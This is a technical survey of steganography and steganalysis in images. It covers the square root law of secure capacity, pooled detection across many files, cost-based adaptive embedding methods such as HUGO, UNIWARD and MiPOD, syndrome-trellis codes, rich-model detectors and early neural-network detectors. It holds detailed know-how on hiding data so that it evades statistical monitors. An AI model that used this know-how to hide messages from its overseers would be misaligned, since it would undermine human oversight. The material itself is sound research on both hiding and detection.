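Most hiders edit a cover they already have and know its statistics only roughly, so D is above zero. The useful question is then how much they can hide while keeping D small. Let the cover consist of n elements, such as pixels, and let the hider overwrite a share β of them. For small β,

D ≈ (n/2) β² I

The factor n is there because the contributions of independent elements add up. The square comes from the shape of the curve. D is zero when β is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat, and the first term that matters is β². The last factor, I, is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of a single element responds to β. Suppose each element is a bit that equals 1 with probability p in a cover, and with probability q where the hider has overwritten it. Then

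I = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p))

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, for instance, I = 1. Solving the formula for D gives the number of changes that keeps D at a chosen level:

nβ = √(2Dn / I)

With I = 1 and D held at 0.02, the hider can make 20 changes among 10,000 elements and 200 among 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much cover allows only ten times as many changes. The last column of the table gives the best detector's approximate error if the hider ignores this limit and overwrites 0.2% of the elements whatever the size of the cover.

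| Cover elements | Changes with D at 0.02 | Share overwritten | P_E if the share stays at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 0.063% | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 0.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 632 | 0.0063% | 0.0008 |

If the hider changes a fixed share of the cover, the trace grows in proportion to n, while the random variation of an innocent cover grows only with √n, so in a large enough cover the trace always exceeds the variation. A better hiding method lowers I. Lowering I from 1 to 0.01 would let the hider make ten times as many changes in every row of the second column, but the numbers in that column would still grow with √n.

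Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, suspected from experiments in 2004 that safe payloads grow more slowly than covers. He conjectured the square root in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sets out a simple case with covers of n independent bits and a payload of m bits, where p and q differ:

- If m/√n grows without limit as n grows, some detector becomes as accurate as one likes.
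- If m/√n tends to zero, every detector gets as close to guessing as one likes.

For the first half, the detector only needs to count the ones. The payload shifts the expected count by m(q − p), so when m grows faster than √n, a threshold between the two expected counts separates covers from stego objects almost perfectly. The second half follows from the formula for D and the fact that processing cannot increase D. In between, when m/√n approaches a constant, the Fisher information determines how low the error rates can go.

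The second half also holds only if the secret key is long enough. A key of k bits can select at most 2^k different sets of positions for the message, and a warden with unlimited computing time could check them all. Ker proved in 2009 that k must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the square root law to hold. With a much shorter key, an accurate detector exists even for payloads that would otherwise be safe, though it might take far too long to run.

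### Evidence from photographs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the simple theorem doesn't apply directly. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, therefore tested the law by experiment, using four detection methods on covers and payloads of many sizes. For JPEG images, they hid data with an improved version of F5 and trained a classifier on 274 statistics of the coefficients. Hidden data was harder to detect in larger images when the payload stayed the same, but easier to detect when the payload grew in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients. Detectability stayed roughly level when the payload grew with the square root of that number. The exponents they fitted for JPEG images were about 0.53, close to the theorem's 0.5 and far from the 1 expected if the safe payload grew in proportion to the number of coefficients.

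An experiment like this shows that the detectors of the time behaved as the theorem predicts, at least for those hiding methods, but it can't test the theorem itself, which is about the best possible detector. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, then proved the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it (a Markov chain), as long as the hider changes elements independently of one another. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for two-dimensional covers in which one pixel's influence on another fades quickly with distance, and later proofs covered some such models.

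The law has held for newer methods. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the JPEG experiment with a program that concentrates its changes in hard-to-predict parts of the picture and a detector that uses 22,510 statistics. Vlasov tested two sets of images, one of 9,539 photographs by a single Flickr user and the other of 10,000 photographs from seven cameras. Payloads proportional to √n again gave roughly constant detectability in both sets, except for the smallest images in the first. Payloads proportional to √n × log n kept detectability slightly more constant. Vlasov trained and tested the detector only once for each combination of image size and payload, so the evidence that the logarithm fits better is tentative.

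### Many objects from one sender

The derivation also holds when the n elements are separate files, such as photographs sent over several years. According to the survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender of n images must keep his total payload proportional to √n or the warden will catch him with near certainty. Ker introduced this version of the problem in 2006 under the names batch steganography, in which the sender splits a message among many covers, and pooled steganalysis, in which the warden combines the evidence from all of them.

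Pooling scores from many objects can make a nearly useless detector accurate. Suppose hidden data raises an object's score by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The best P_E on a single object is then 0.46. The average of many scores fluctuates less than a single score, so if a sender hides data in every object, P_E for the sender falls to 0.16 after 100 objects and 0.02 after 400.

To stay safe, the hider has to put less and less into each new object. If the total he can safely hide in k objects is c√k, the next object adds only about c/(2√k). The 10,000th object can carry about 1/200 of what the first one did. This assumes the monitor keeps every object and can tell which ones come from the same sender.

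The hider's choice of how to split the message and the monitor's choice of how to pool the evidence depend on each other. Averaging the scores works well if the hider spreads the payload evenly, but looking for a few extreme scores works better if the hider packs it all into a few objects. Each side would therefore benefit from choosing second, and Ker notes that the game has no solution in which both keep to one fixed strategy. In 2010 he still counted good pooling strategies among the open problems.

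A monitor who watches a whole network can also compare senders. Suppose 1,000 people post 400 pictures each, and one of them hides data, which raises each picture's score by a fifth of a standard deviation. That person's average is 4 standard errors above the norm. The highest average among the other 999 will typically be about 3.2 standard errors above the norm by chance, so the guilty sender ranks first about three times in four. With 1,000 pictures each, the guilty sender's average would be 6.3 standard errors above the norm and almost always rank first.

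With this comparison, the monitor does not need to calibrate a threshold on separate data. But the calculation assumes that innocent senders differ only by chance, when in fact they use different cameras and software. An innocent sender with unusual equipment may stand out more than the hider. Someone also ranks first when nobody is hiding anything, so ranking first justifies a closer look but does not prove that the sender is hiding something.

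Hiders, too, can use a detector to decide how to split a message. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) gave the sender a trained detector. The sender used it to find the images whose scores barely change when they carry hidden data, and put most of the payload into those. The warden pooled the scores from his own detector, and the researchers looked for the payload that kept his P_E at 0.2 as the collection grew from 16 to 4,096 images.

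When both sides had the same detector and the sender spread the payload carefully, the safe payload grew as the number of images, n, to the power of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. Over this range, 256 times as many images allowed roughly 84 times as much payload, where the square root would give 16 times. The exponent was higher because a larger collection contains more images that hardly respond to embedding. If the share of images whose squared response lies below a small value x is proportional to x^b, a greedy sender, who fills the least responsive images to capacity, has a safe payload proportional to n^(1/(1+b)). The square root corresponds to b = 1, but the four detectors in the study had b between 0.33 and 0.47.

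This does not contradict the theorems. The proof for hiders who choose their positions within an image assumes there is no substantial supply of free places, but the detectors seemed to find such places in these images. A better detector might respond to them. The exponent, and with it the advantage, generally fell when the two sides had different detectors, even if the sender's was better. It was lowest, at 0.13, when a greedy sender with an older type of detector faced a warden with a neural network. That sender could hide only about twice as much in 4,096 images as in 16.

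### Where the law does not apply

A hider who knows the cover distribution exactly can hide more than the square root law allows. The earlier source of independent bits, 20% of them ones, can be compressed to about 0.72 of its length. If the hider feeds an encrypted message into a decompressor built for this source, the output has exactly the statistics of a cover. A million elements hold about 722,000 hidden bits, and no test can detect them. Van Le and Kurosawa based a hiding method on this kind of coding.

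Wang and Moulin prove in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that perfectly secure hiding at a constant rate is possible even if the hider has to stay close to a given cover. They start from a code that preserves how often each value occurs and apply it to the elements in a secret random order. If the elements are independent, the result has exactly the same distribution as the covers. In the simplest case, the cover is a string of fair coin tosses, and overwriting it with encrypted bits leaves the distribution unchanged. The hiding programs of the 1990s would have been perfectly secure if the last bits of pixels had been fair coin tosses.

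Perfect security depends on the hider knowing the cover's distribution exactly. Suppose the hider with the decompressor believes that 20.1% of the bits are ones when the true figure is 20%. Over a million elements, this error produces a D of about 3.1, and a monitor who knows the true figure can reach a P_E of about 0.11. Errors in the hider's model of the cover accumulate just as the changes in the square root law do. Filler and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure method for covers as complex as digital media, because nobody knows their distribution perfectly.

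What the monitor doesn't know matters just as much. If he knows only that the share of ones lies between 19% and 21%, he has no grounds for objecting to 20.1%, however many bits he sees. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) analysed a related problem in which a sender either stays silent or transmits over a noisy line, and an eavesdropper with a worse connection tries to tell which. If everyone knows the noise levels exactly, the length of message the sender can hide grows in proportion to √n. If the noise levels are known only to lie within certain ranges, and those ranges meet some conditions, it grows in proportion to n, because the extra errors the sender causes could be ordinary noise.

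That result is the clearest reason not to treat the square root law as a guarantee for monitors. The accurate detector in Ker's theorem requires a model of innocent objects that becomes more precise as n grows. A monitor with only a vague model of innocent behaviour can collect evidence for years without becoming more certain whether anything is hidden. Che and colleagues attribute the conflict between square-root and linear results to a disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

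The logarithmic factor is a smaller exception. The law limits the number of changes, but each change can carry more than one bit if the hider has many places to choose from. F5's matrix encoding can hide two bits in three elements, 8 bits in 255, or 12 bits in 4,095, with at most one change in each case. The 20 changes allowed among 10,000 elements can thus carry 160 bits, and the 200 allowed among 1,000,000 can carry 2,400. With 100 times as many elements, the hider can send 15 times as many bits, rather than the 10 times that the square root alone would give. Not every model has this factor. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) derives an upper limit on the hidden information that is a constant times √n.

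### Wardens who alter what they forward

An active warden can destroy any message hidden in the last bits of a picture's pixels by randomizing all of those bits. This also alters innocent pictures, so the theory limits how much the warden may change.

Wang and Moulin model such a warden as a noisy line between sender and recipient. Noise reduces how much a perfectly informed hider can send, but it takes a lot to stop him. Suppose the covers are fair coin tosses and the warden flips a tenth of them at random. With a suitable error-correcting code, the hider can still send about 0.53 bits per element. To reduce this to zero, the warden would have to flip half of the bits, which amounts to replacing the cover.

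Noise hurts an imperfect hider more than a perfect one, because he can make only a limited number of changes without raising his risk of detection, and redundancy uses some of them up. If an error-correcting code triples the length of his message, he can send only about a third as much at the same risk. Matrix encoding suffers most, because a warden who flips one element in a thousand alters about four in each block of 4,095, which is usually enough to garble all 12 bits hidden there. The extra capacity from the logarithmic factor therefore requires a channel that is nearly free of noise.

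Hopper and colleagues studied robust steganography, in which the warden alters messages as wartime censors did. Those censors crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random. If a warden could replace every letter with an unrelated one, no hidden message would get through, so his interference must be limited somehow. Hopper and colleagues define such a limit and construct a method that remains secure and decodable within it, provided the sender can draw repeatedly from the cover source. A sender with a good sampler can still communicate under moderate tampering, but more slowly.

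A warden can also use the recipient as a detector, by forwarding altered copies of a suspicious object and watching whether the recipient reacts as if a message had arrived. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, define security against a warden who can submit his own objects to the decoder, choosing each one based on earlier answers. They show that any hiding method that meets this standard is also a public-key encryption method that withstands the corresponding attack, so the standard is at least as demanding as one of the strictest in cryptography. Even if stego objects have exactly the same distribution as covers, a recipient who responds to the warden's probes can still give the hider away.

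## Content-adaptive hiding against large feature sets, 2006 to 2014

A hider who cannot match the cover's distribution exactly can still choose where to make his changes. A change of one brightness level may show up in a clear sky, where each pixel is nearly the same as its neighbour, but hardly ever in a photograph of gravel. The Fisher information in the square root law varies from pixel to pixel in this way, and the hider gains by making his changes where it is low. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) traces this idea, now called adaptive embedding, to an essay that Crandall posted on a mailing list in 1998. Crandall proposed that an encoder should score every way of hiding the next few bits by how conspicuous it would be, then choose the least conspicuous. The idea became a general method only around 2010, once hiders had a code that worked with any set of scores.

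### A cost for every change

The program first gives each pixel i a cost ρᵢ, which represents the harm done by changing it. The total distortion is the sum of the costs of all the pixels that change. F5 is a special case in which every change has a cost of 1. A pixel that must not change gets an infinite cost.

JPEG hiders had a natural way early on to measure the distortion each change adds. A sender who still has the uncompressed picture knows the value of each coefficient before rounding. A value of 3.4 rounds to 3, with an error of 0.4. Rounding it to 4 instead gives an error of 0.6, so the change adds 0.2. For a value of 3.1, the same change adds 0.8. In general, rounding a coefficient the other way adds 1 − 2e to the error, where e is the original rounding error. Kim, Duric and Richards used rounding errors in 2006 to choose among the changes that a matrix code allowed.

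With the costs fixed, the best strategy follows from a calculation familiar from statistical physics. Among all ways of hiding a given number of bits, the one with the lowest average distortion changes each pixel independently with probability

πᵢ = e^(−λρᵢ) / (1 + e^(−λρᵢ))

The odds of a change therefore fall exponentially with its cost. The sender uses the same λ for every pixel and sets it so that the picture carries the whole message. A pixel that changes with probability π can carry at most h(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂ (1 − π) bits.

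The table shows this calculation for four pixels with costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With λ = ln 2, every extra unit of cost halves the odds of a change.

| Cost | Odds of a change | Probability | Bits carried | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.333 | 0.918 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.200 | 0.722 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | 0.059 | 0.323 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 1 to 256 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
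| Sum | | 0.596 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A hider who treated all four pixels alike would change each with probability 0.11 to carry the same two bits. He would make fewer changes, 0.44 on average instead of 0.60, but his average distortion would be 1.65 instead of 1.00. F5's matrix encoding was designed to make as few changes as possible, whereas adaptive embedding allows extra changes where they do little harm.

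Adding up the distortion assigned to each change is an approximation, since two neighboring changes can do more or less harm than the same changes far apart. Filler developed a method that accounts for these interactions. In his tests, it beat simple addition only at larger payloads and in one of two image collections.

### Syndrome-trellis codes

The formula gives the ideal probabilities, but the sender must embed a particular message. The recipient must also be able to read it without knowing the costs, which the sender computed from a cover the recipient never sees. As in F5, the recipient computes each message bit as the parity of a fixed group of pixels. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that makes all the parities match the message.

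The same four pixels, in the order a, b, c, d, have costs of 4, 1, 8 and 2. The sender encodes the first message bit as the parity of the last bits of a, b and c, and the second as the parity of the last bits of b, c and d. If both parities are already right, he changes nothing. If both are wrong, he changes b, at a cost of 1. If only the second is wrong, he changes d, at a cost of 2. If only the first is wrong, he changes both b and d, at a cost of 3, because changing a would cost 4. Over random messages, the average cost is 1.5, compared with 3.75 for writing the two bits into two pixels picked without regard to cost, and with the minimum of 1.00.

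Longer codes come closer to the minimum, but finding the least distorting changes soon takes too much computation. For arbitrary groups of pixels the problem is NP-hard, as *Syndrome Trellis Codes for sampling* points out, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler developed with Jan Judas and Jessica Fridrich, avoid this by restricting the groups so that each message bit depends only on a short stretch of pixels, with neighbouring stretches overlapping.

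The sender's program goes through the picture pixel by pixel. At any point, only the next h message bits are unfinished, so there are at most 2^h combinations of partial parities. For each combination, the program stores the set of changes that produces it with the least distortion and discards the others. Whenever a stretch ends, it discards every combination that gives the wrong message bit. At the end of the picture, it traces the surviving path with the least distortion back to the start. Engineers had long used this procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, to decode noisy transmissions.

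Raising h by one doubles the work and brings the result closer to the minimum. Filler typically used values of h between 6 and 15, and an ordinary desktop computer processed a million pixels in one to five seconds. The codes also worked with forbidden pixels. In one test he ruled out changes to 80% of a million pixels and hid a quarter of a bit per usable pixel. The program had to change a forbidden pixel in about 0.9% of attempts, rising to 24% at half a bit per usable pixel. When this happens, the sender can shuffle the pixels differently and try again.

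These codes separated setting the costs from coding the message. Since the coding was now close to optimal for almost any costs, most later hiding methods differed only in how they set them.

### HUGO

In 2010 Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas presented HUGO, short for Highly Undetectable steGO, in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. They derived the penalty for changing each pixel from the kind of statistics that detectors were using. The leading detector for uncompressed pictures at the time used a feature set called SPAM. SPAM takes the differences between neighbouring pixels along a line, limits them to the range −3 to 3, and records how often each sequence of three differences occurs. There are 7³ = 343 such sequences. SPAM handles diagonal lines separately from horizontal and vertical ones, which makes 686 features.

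HUGO used the same kind of counts, called co-occurrences, but let the differences run from −90 to 90. That gives 181³ sequences, or nearly 12 million counts for the two kinds of line. The cost of changing a pixel is the weighted sum of all the changes it causes in these counts. With the default settings, the weight of a sequence of differences (d₁, d₂, d₃) is

w = 1 / (1 + √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²))

Four equal pixels in a row have differences of zero and a weight of 1. A row with differences of 20, −15 and 30 has a weight of about 0.025, so disturbing it counts a fortieth as much. HUGO therefore makes most of its changes in rough areas, where any one sequence of differences is rare and a detector has little data to learn its normal frequency from.

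The designers believed that such a large model favoured the hider. A detector has to learn from examples what the counts normally look like, and it cannot learn this for millions of counts from a few thousand pictures. The hider already has the cover and only needs to compute how a change would alter its counts. As Filler put it, "it is easier to preserve a model than to learn it". The model's size was also meant to prevent a known weakness of hiding methods tuned to small feature sets.

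At the same level of security, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could. Filler obtained similar results with a related method that used about 500 million counts. On about 10,800 photographs, a detector with SPAM features did no better than chance at payloads below 0.15 bpp. On 3,322 scans of film photographs, which are noisier, it did no better than chance even at 0.45 bpp. Filler suggested that the changes fell on pixels that the SPAM features did not cover. If so, the results showed that SPAM was poorly suited to detecting the new methods, but were little evidence of how well a better detector could do.

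One of Filler's other results suggested that the costs were imperfect. He compared a sender who hides the same amount in every picture with one who accepts the same distortion in every picture and so hides more in rough pictures than in smooth ones. If distortion measured detectability correctly, the second sender should always be harder to detect. This held only up to a certain payload, above which the second sender was easier to detect.

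### The BOSS contest

Bas, Filler and Pevný developed HUGO for the public challenge BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), which according to Chaumont and Kouider (2012) ran from 9 September 2010 to 10 January 2011. Participants received 1,000 test pictures and had to say which contained a message hidden by HUGO at 0.4 bits per pixel. The hiding program was public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and the organisers supplied a large set of covers, so anyone could produce training examples.

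The winners, a Binghamton University team that included Fridrich and Jan Kodovský, classified 80.3% of the pictures correctly, whereas guessing would have scored about 50%. Gul and Kurugollu came second with 76.8%, using a method that selected its features automatically, and the third-placed entry scored 67%. During the contest, accuracy against HUGO at this payload rose from about 65% to 81%. Participants also had to cope with test pictures that differed in origin from the training pictures.

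The contest fairly tested the claim that a huge model leaves a detector nothing to use. The claim held up fairly well against the detectors that existed when HUGO appeared. Other researchers then halved the error rate in four months, once they had the program and a reason to study it. HUGO did not change during those months, so the contest measured how well a fixed method resists detection, which is the normal situation for anyone who publishes a hiding program. The winning score was still far from what a practical monitor would need.

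Since the contest, most papers on the subject have reported error rates on a later version of the organisers' picture collection, BOSSbase. That version contains 10,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. This makes results easy to compare, but both sides have also refined their methods on the same photographs.

### Where the model stopped

HUGO had another flaw, unrelated to the size of the detector. Its model stopped abruptly at a difference of 90 between neighbouring pixels. Changing a difference from 90 to 91 altered the model's counts, but changing one from 95 to 96 did not, so that pair added nothing to the distortion HUGO calculated. HUGO therefore treated pixels on the two sides of the limit differently, which disturbed the histogram of differences around 90, where an untouched photograph shows nothing unusual.

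Kodovský, Fridrich and Vojtěch Holub showed in 2011 how much this helped a detector. They started with a detector that used 338 features and had an error of 19.58%. Adding four features taken from the histogram near the limit cut the error by about a third, to 12.84%. Raising HUGO's limit from 90 to 255, the largest possible difference between two 8-bit pixels, removed the flaw, and later comparisons used this setting.

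HUGO's model of nearly 12 million statistics did not prevent detection with a histogram that a person could plot and inspect. The size of a model is a poor guide to what it covers. HUGO's statistics were all counts of one kind, and a detector could use any other kind that the designers had not considered.

Two other methods failed in a related way, by fitting one detector's features too closely. The Feature-Correction Method hid a message in a JPEG, then changed the image further to bring a known detector's features back towards their values in the cover. These changes made the message easier to detect with a slightly different set of features. This was one reason HUGO's designers chose such a large model.

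The second was a JPEG method that Filler and Fridrich tuned by computer. They used a formula with adjustable parameters to assign a distortion to each coefficient change, based on nearby coefficients in the same block and in neighbouring blocks. An optimisation program then searched for the parameter values that made covers and stego images hardest to tell apart with 548 features then in use. The method did well against those features, but Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub found that a modest change to the feature set made it detectable. *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* (2014) concludes more generally that, unless the features describe the cover source completely, tuning a method to them can make it more detectable to a monitor who uses other features.

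Tuning can thus backfire in the same way as the corrections of the early 2000s. A monitor can exploit this with little effort by keeping some features secret. Once the monitor publishes them, the hider can include them in the next round of tuning.

### Rich models and ensemble classifiers

In *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, Fridrich and Kodovský (2012) drew on the Binghamton group's experience with HUGO to develop a general method, which combines many different sets of statistics rather than relying on one. Each set is computed from a noise residual, the difference between a pixel and a prediction of it from its neighbours. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the picture's content and leaves the noise, where the message is hidden. The simplest prediction is the value of the next pixel. Others are the average of the pixels on either side or a weighted sum over a small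 square. Some sets use the largest or smallest of several residuals.

The detector rounds the residuals coarsely, cuts them off at −2 and 2, and counts how often each of the 5⁴ = 625 possible patterns of four adjacent values occurs. A pattern, its mirror image and its negative should be equally common in a natural picture, so the detector can merge their counts, which leaves 169. Two such sets, for different directions, make a submodel of 338 features. Where a residual takes the largest or smallest of several values, a pattern and its negative are no longer equivalent, and the submodel has 325 features. Binghamton University's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* lists 106 submodels in the complete set, known as the spatial rich model or SRM, with 34,671 features in total, about fifty times as many as in SPAM. The JPEG version has 22,510 features, and Pevný and Ker used it on Flickr photographs.

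The rich model still had only a tiny fraction as many features as HUGO's model had counts, but their variety mattered more than their number. HUGO's model used only pixels in a straight line, whereas some of the rich model's predictions use a whole square of neighbours. A hider would now have to keep a hundred different kinds of count close to normal, and each change that corrected one would disturb several others.

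The standard classifiers of the time were too slow for so many features, and with only about 10,000 covers to train on, they were also likely to fit accidental patterns in the training pictures. The Binghamton group instead used an ensemble of simple classifiers. Each was trained on a random selection of the features and a random sample of the pictures, and used the weighted sum of its features that best separated covers from stego images. The classifiers then voted. The researchers estimated the error from the pictures each classifier had not trained on, so they could choose settings without a separate test set.

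Filler's argument about preserving and learning was thus half right. No detector learned the normal values of 12 million counts, but a detector only needs to find some combination of features that embedding shifts by more than its natural variation. When labelled examples are available in any quantity, this is much easier than fully describing unmodified images.

### WOW, UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD

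Hiders responded by improving how they chose which pixels to change. HUGO had treated any area where neighbouring pixels differed sharply as a good place to hide data, including the edge of a wall or a window frame. Pixel values change sharply across such an edge but vary little along it, which helps the rich model predict them.

Holub and Fridrich's WOW (wavelet obtained weights, 2012) therefore applies three filters at each pixel to measure how rough the surroundings are horizontally, vertically and diagonally. Each filter yields a number that is high if a change would be hard to see in that direction, and the pixel's cost is the sum of the reciprocals. One predictable direction is enough to make the cost high. Values of 10, 10 and 10 give a cost of 0.3, but values of 10, 10 and 0.1 give 10.2.

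Their next method, UNIWARD (universal wavelet relative distortion), uses the same kind of filters in a simpler formula. Let W be the output of a filter at one position in the cover, and W′ its output after a change. The cost of the change is

ρ = Σ |W − W′| / (σ + |W|)

The sum runs over all three filters and every position that the change affects. The same disturbance adds little to the sum where the filter output is already large and a lot where it is close to zero. The constant σ prevents division by zero. In a test picture of a building with pillars, HUGO made many of its changes along the edges of the pillars, while S-UNIWARD, the pixel version of the new method, made almost all of its changes in the textured areas.

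The formula also works for JPEGs, where it is called J-UNIWARD. The program changes a coefficient, decompresses the file, and measures how the filter outputs change in the resulting picture. One coefficient affects a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which in turn affect 23 by 23 outputs of each filter. In *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, J-UNIWARD was tested against a detector with 35,263 features. It was clearly harder to detect than two earlier methods, an improved F5 and UED, at all three compression qualities tested.

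A third version, SI-UNIWARD, uses the rounding errors available to a sender who has the uncompressed picture, and it exposed a flaw in how hiders had been using them. A coefficient of exactly 2.5 has a rounding error of one half, so the rule 1 − 2e assigns zero cost to rounding it the other way, even though that is still a change. Because of the arithmetic of the JPEG transform, exact halves are much more common for four of the 64 wave patterns than for the others. The programs therefore made most of their changes in those four, and the detector could pick this up. At high picture quality, its error levelled off at about 25% to 30% for small and medium payloads, when it should have risen towards 50% as the message shrank. Forbidding changes to exact halves in those four patterns largely solved the problem. As with HUGO's limit of 90, changes were concentrated where the cost function wrongly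 set their cost at zero.

HILL, which appeared in 2014, is simpler still. It finds rough areas with one high-pass filter, which removes smooth content, and averages the result over a small neighbourhood. Each pixel's cost is the reciprocal of this average. HILL then averages the costs over a larger neighbourhood, which gives neighbouring pixels similar costs, so that changes gather in whole textured regions and depend less on chance variation in single pixels.

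All these costs were educated guesses, which their designers tested on detectors and adjusted. *Efficient Steganography in JPEG Images by Minimizing Performance of Optimal Detector* calls such costs ad hoc and objects that they yield little insight beyond the test results. MiPOD, introduced shortly after this period in *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*, starts from a statistical model instead. It treats the noise in each pixel as a bell curve with its own standard deviation sᵢ, which the program estimates from the surroundings. If βᵢ is the chance that a pixel goes up by one, and also the chance that it goes down by one, the KL divergence between cover and stego object is approximately

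Σ βᵢ² / sᵢ⁴

This is the formula behind the square root law, with a separate Fisher information of 2/sᵢ⁴ for each pixel. At equal change probabilities, a pixel with four times the noise adds 1/256 as much to the divergence. MiPOD chooses the probabilities that minimise the sum for a given payload, then converts them into costs, ρᵢ = ln(1/βᵢ − 2), for a syndrome-trellis code. The model also gives the power of the best possible detector, but only for pictures that follow the model, which real photographs do only roughly.

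On BOSSbase at 0.4 bpp, the rich model's detection error is about 0.20 for both WOW and S-UNIWARD, and about 0.25 for HILL and MiPOD. At 0.1 bpp it is 0.40 or higher for all four. A hider who kept to small messages was therefore quite safe from the best feature-based detector when it judged each image separately. Even a detector with an error of 0.20 would be of little use for screening real traffic, where hidden messages are rare.

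These figures come from conditions that favour both the detector and the hider. The detector has trained on the kind of photograph, the hiding method and the exact payload it is tested on. In most of these experiments, the hider is a simulator that changes pixels with the ideal probabilities, so it performs slightly better than a working code can. *Universal distortion function* concedes that the set-up is artificial, but defends it as a way of comparing hiding methods.

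### Using the hider's costs against him

Unlike LSB matching, adaptive embedding lets the monitor estimate where changes are likely. By Kerckhoffs's principle, he knows the cost formula and can apply it to the suspect picture. Embedding changes each pixel value by at most one step, so the costs he computes are close to those the hider used. He does not know the payload, which determines λ, but a guess is usually good enough. Researchers call the resulting map of likely changes the selection channel.

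A simple calculation shows how much the map can help a detector. Suppose the detector sums some measurement over all pixels, and the hidden message shifts the total by one standard deviation, which gives a P_E of 0.31. If all the changes lie in a known tenth of the picture, the detector can sum over that tenth alone. The shift stays the same, but the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √10, so the shift is now 3.2 standard deviations and P_E is 0.06. The real gain is smaller, because the hider has chosen the noisiest tenth and the map is not exact.

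Holub and Fridrich found the effect in their own method. The 2013 version of S-UNIWARD set σ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, just enough to avoid dividing by zero. Wherever a filter output was nearly zero, even within a texture, the distortion assigned to a change became enormous. The change probabilities became too sensitive to the content, and their map showed narrow streaks of high and low values where the picture changed much less abruptly. The rich model did not detect the streaks because it collects its counts over the whole picture.

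To exploit the streaks, the researchers sorted pairs of neighbouring pixels into three groups by whether the map gave both pixels a low probability of change, both a high one, or one of each. For each group they made a histogram of the differences within pairs, from −10 to 10. The detector used the pairs with low probabilities, which the hider had mostly left alone, as a sample of the picture's untouched noise and compared the other groups with them. The baseline therefore came from the suspect file itself, as in calibration. The histograms gave 63 features, which were enough to detect the 2013 version reliably. Setting σ to 1 removed the streaks, and adding the 63 features to the rich model no longer lowered its error.

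In *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*, Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014) built the map of change probabilities into the rich model. The ordinary model adds 1 to a pattern's count each time the pattern appears in a group of four neighbouring residuals. Their version, maxSRM, instead adds the highest of the group's four change probabilities, so a patch of gravel counts much more than a patch of sky. Even a rough map substantially improved detection of three adaptive methods.

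They also observed that detectors of this type seemed to gain most against the methods that concentrated their changes most. On BOSSbase at 0.1 bpp, the ordinary rich model has an error of about 0.40 for both WOW and S-UNIWARD. A detector of this type lowers the error to about 0.30 for WOW, but only to about 0.37 for S-UNIWARD. At 0.4 bpp, its error is about 0.15 for WOW, 0.19 for S-UNIWARD, and a little over 0.2 for HILL and MiPOD. Denemark, Fridrich and Comesaña-Alfaro (2016) refined the weighting in *Improving Selection-Channel-Aware Steganalysis Features*. Because a residual depends on several pixels, they weighted it by the expected change in the residual itself, which improved detection of four adaptive methods.

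Colour pictures gave the monitor a similar advantage. An adaptive method that processes red, green and blue separately finds the same textured areas in all three channels and tends to change the same pixels in each. In *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images*, Goljan, Fridrich and Cogranne (2014) added features that compare the channels. These seemed to improve detection of adaptive methods such as WOW much more than detection of LSB matching, which spreads its changes evenly.

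If the hider puts every change in the roughest parts of the image, the monitor can focus there, but spreading the changes out puts some where they are easier to detect. The best balance depends on what the monitor does, so some researchers have treated the choice as a game. A map of the change probabilities still helped the monitor after neural networks replaced hand-made features. In *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), a network that learned its own filters from raw pixels became more accurate when given this map as a second input.

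## Neural networks as detectors, 2015 to 2026

The designers of rich models had to guess which statistics a hidden message would disturb. A convolutional neural network can learn useful statistics from labelled examples, and also learn how to combine them to decide whether an image contains a message. By 2012 such networks were beating older methods at recognising objects in photographs. They took several more years to overtake rich models, and researchers had to change the networks' design first.

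### Why ordinary image networks failed

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid of numbers, and the next layer applies its own filters to that grid. Between layers the network usually pools, replacing each small block of numbers with its average or maximum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on the labelled examples.

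Averaging neighboring pixels suits object recognition, because slight noise does not change which object a picture shows. A hidden message, however, is itself slight noise. Embedding changes some pixel values by one step, while the picture's own content varies by tens of steps. If the changes are independent and go up as often as down, averaging blocks of four pixels halves their typical size, but in a smooth area the content stays as strong as before. Averaging also leaves the network only a quarter as many values to gather evidence from.

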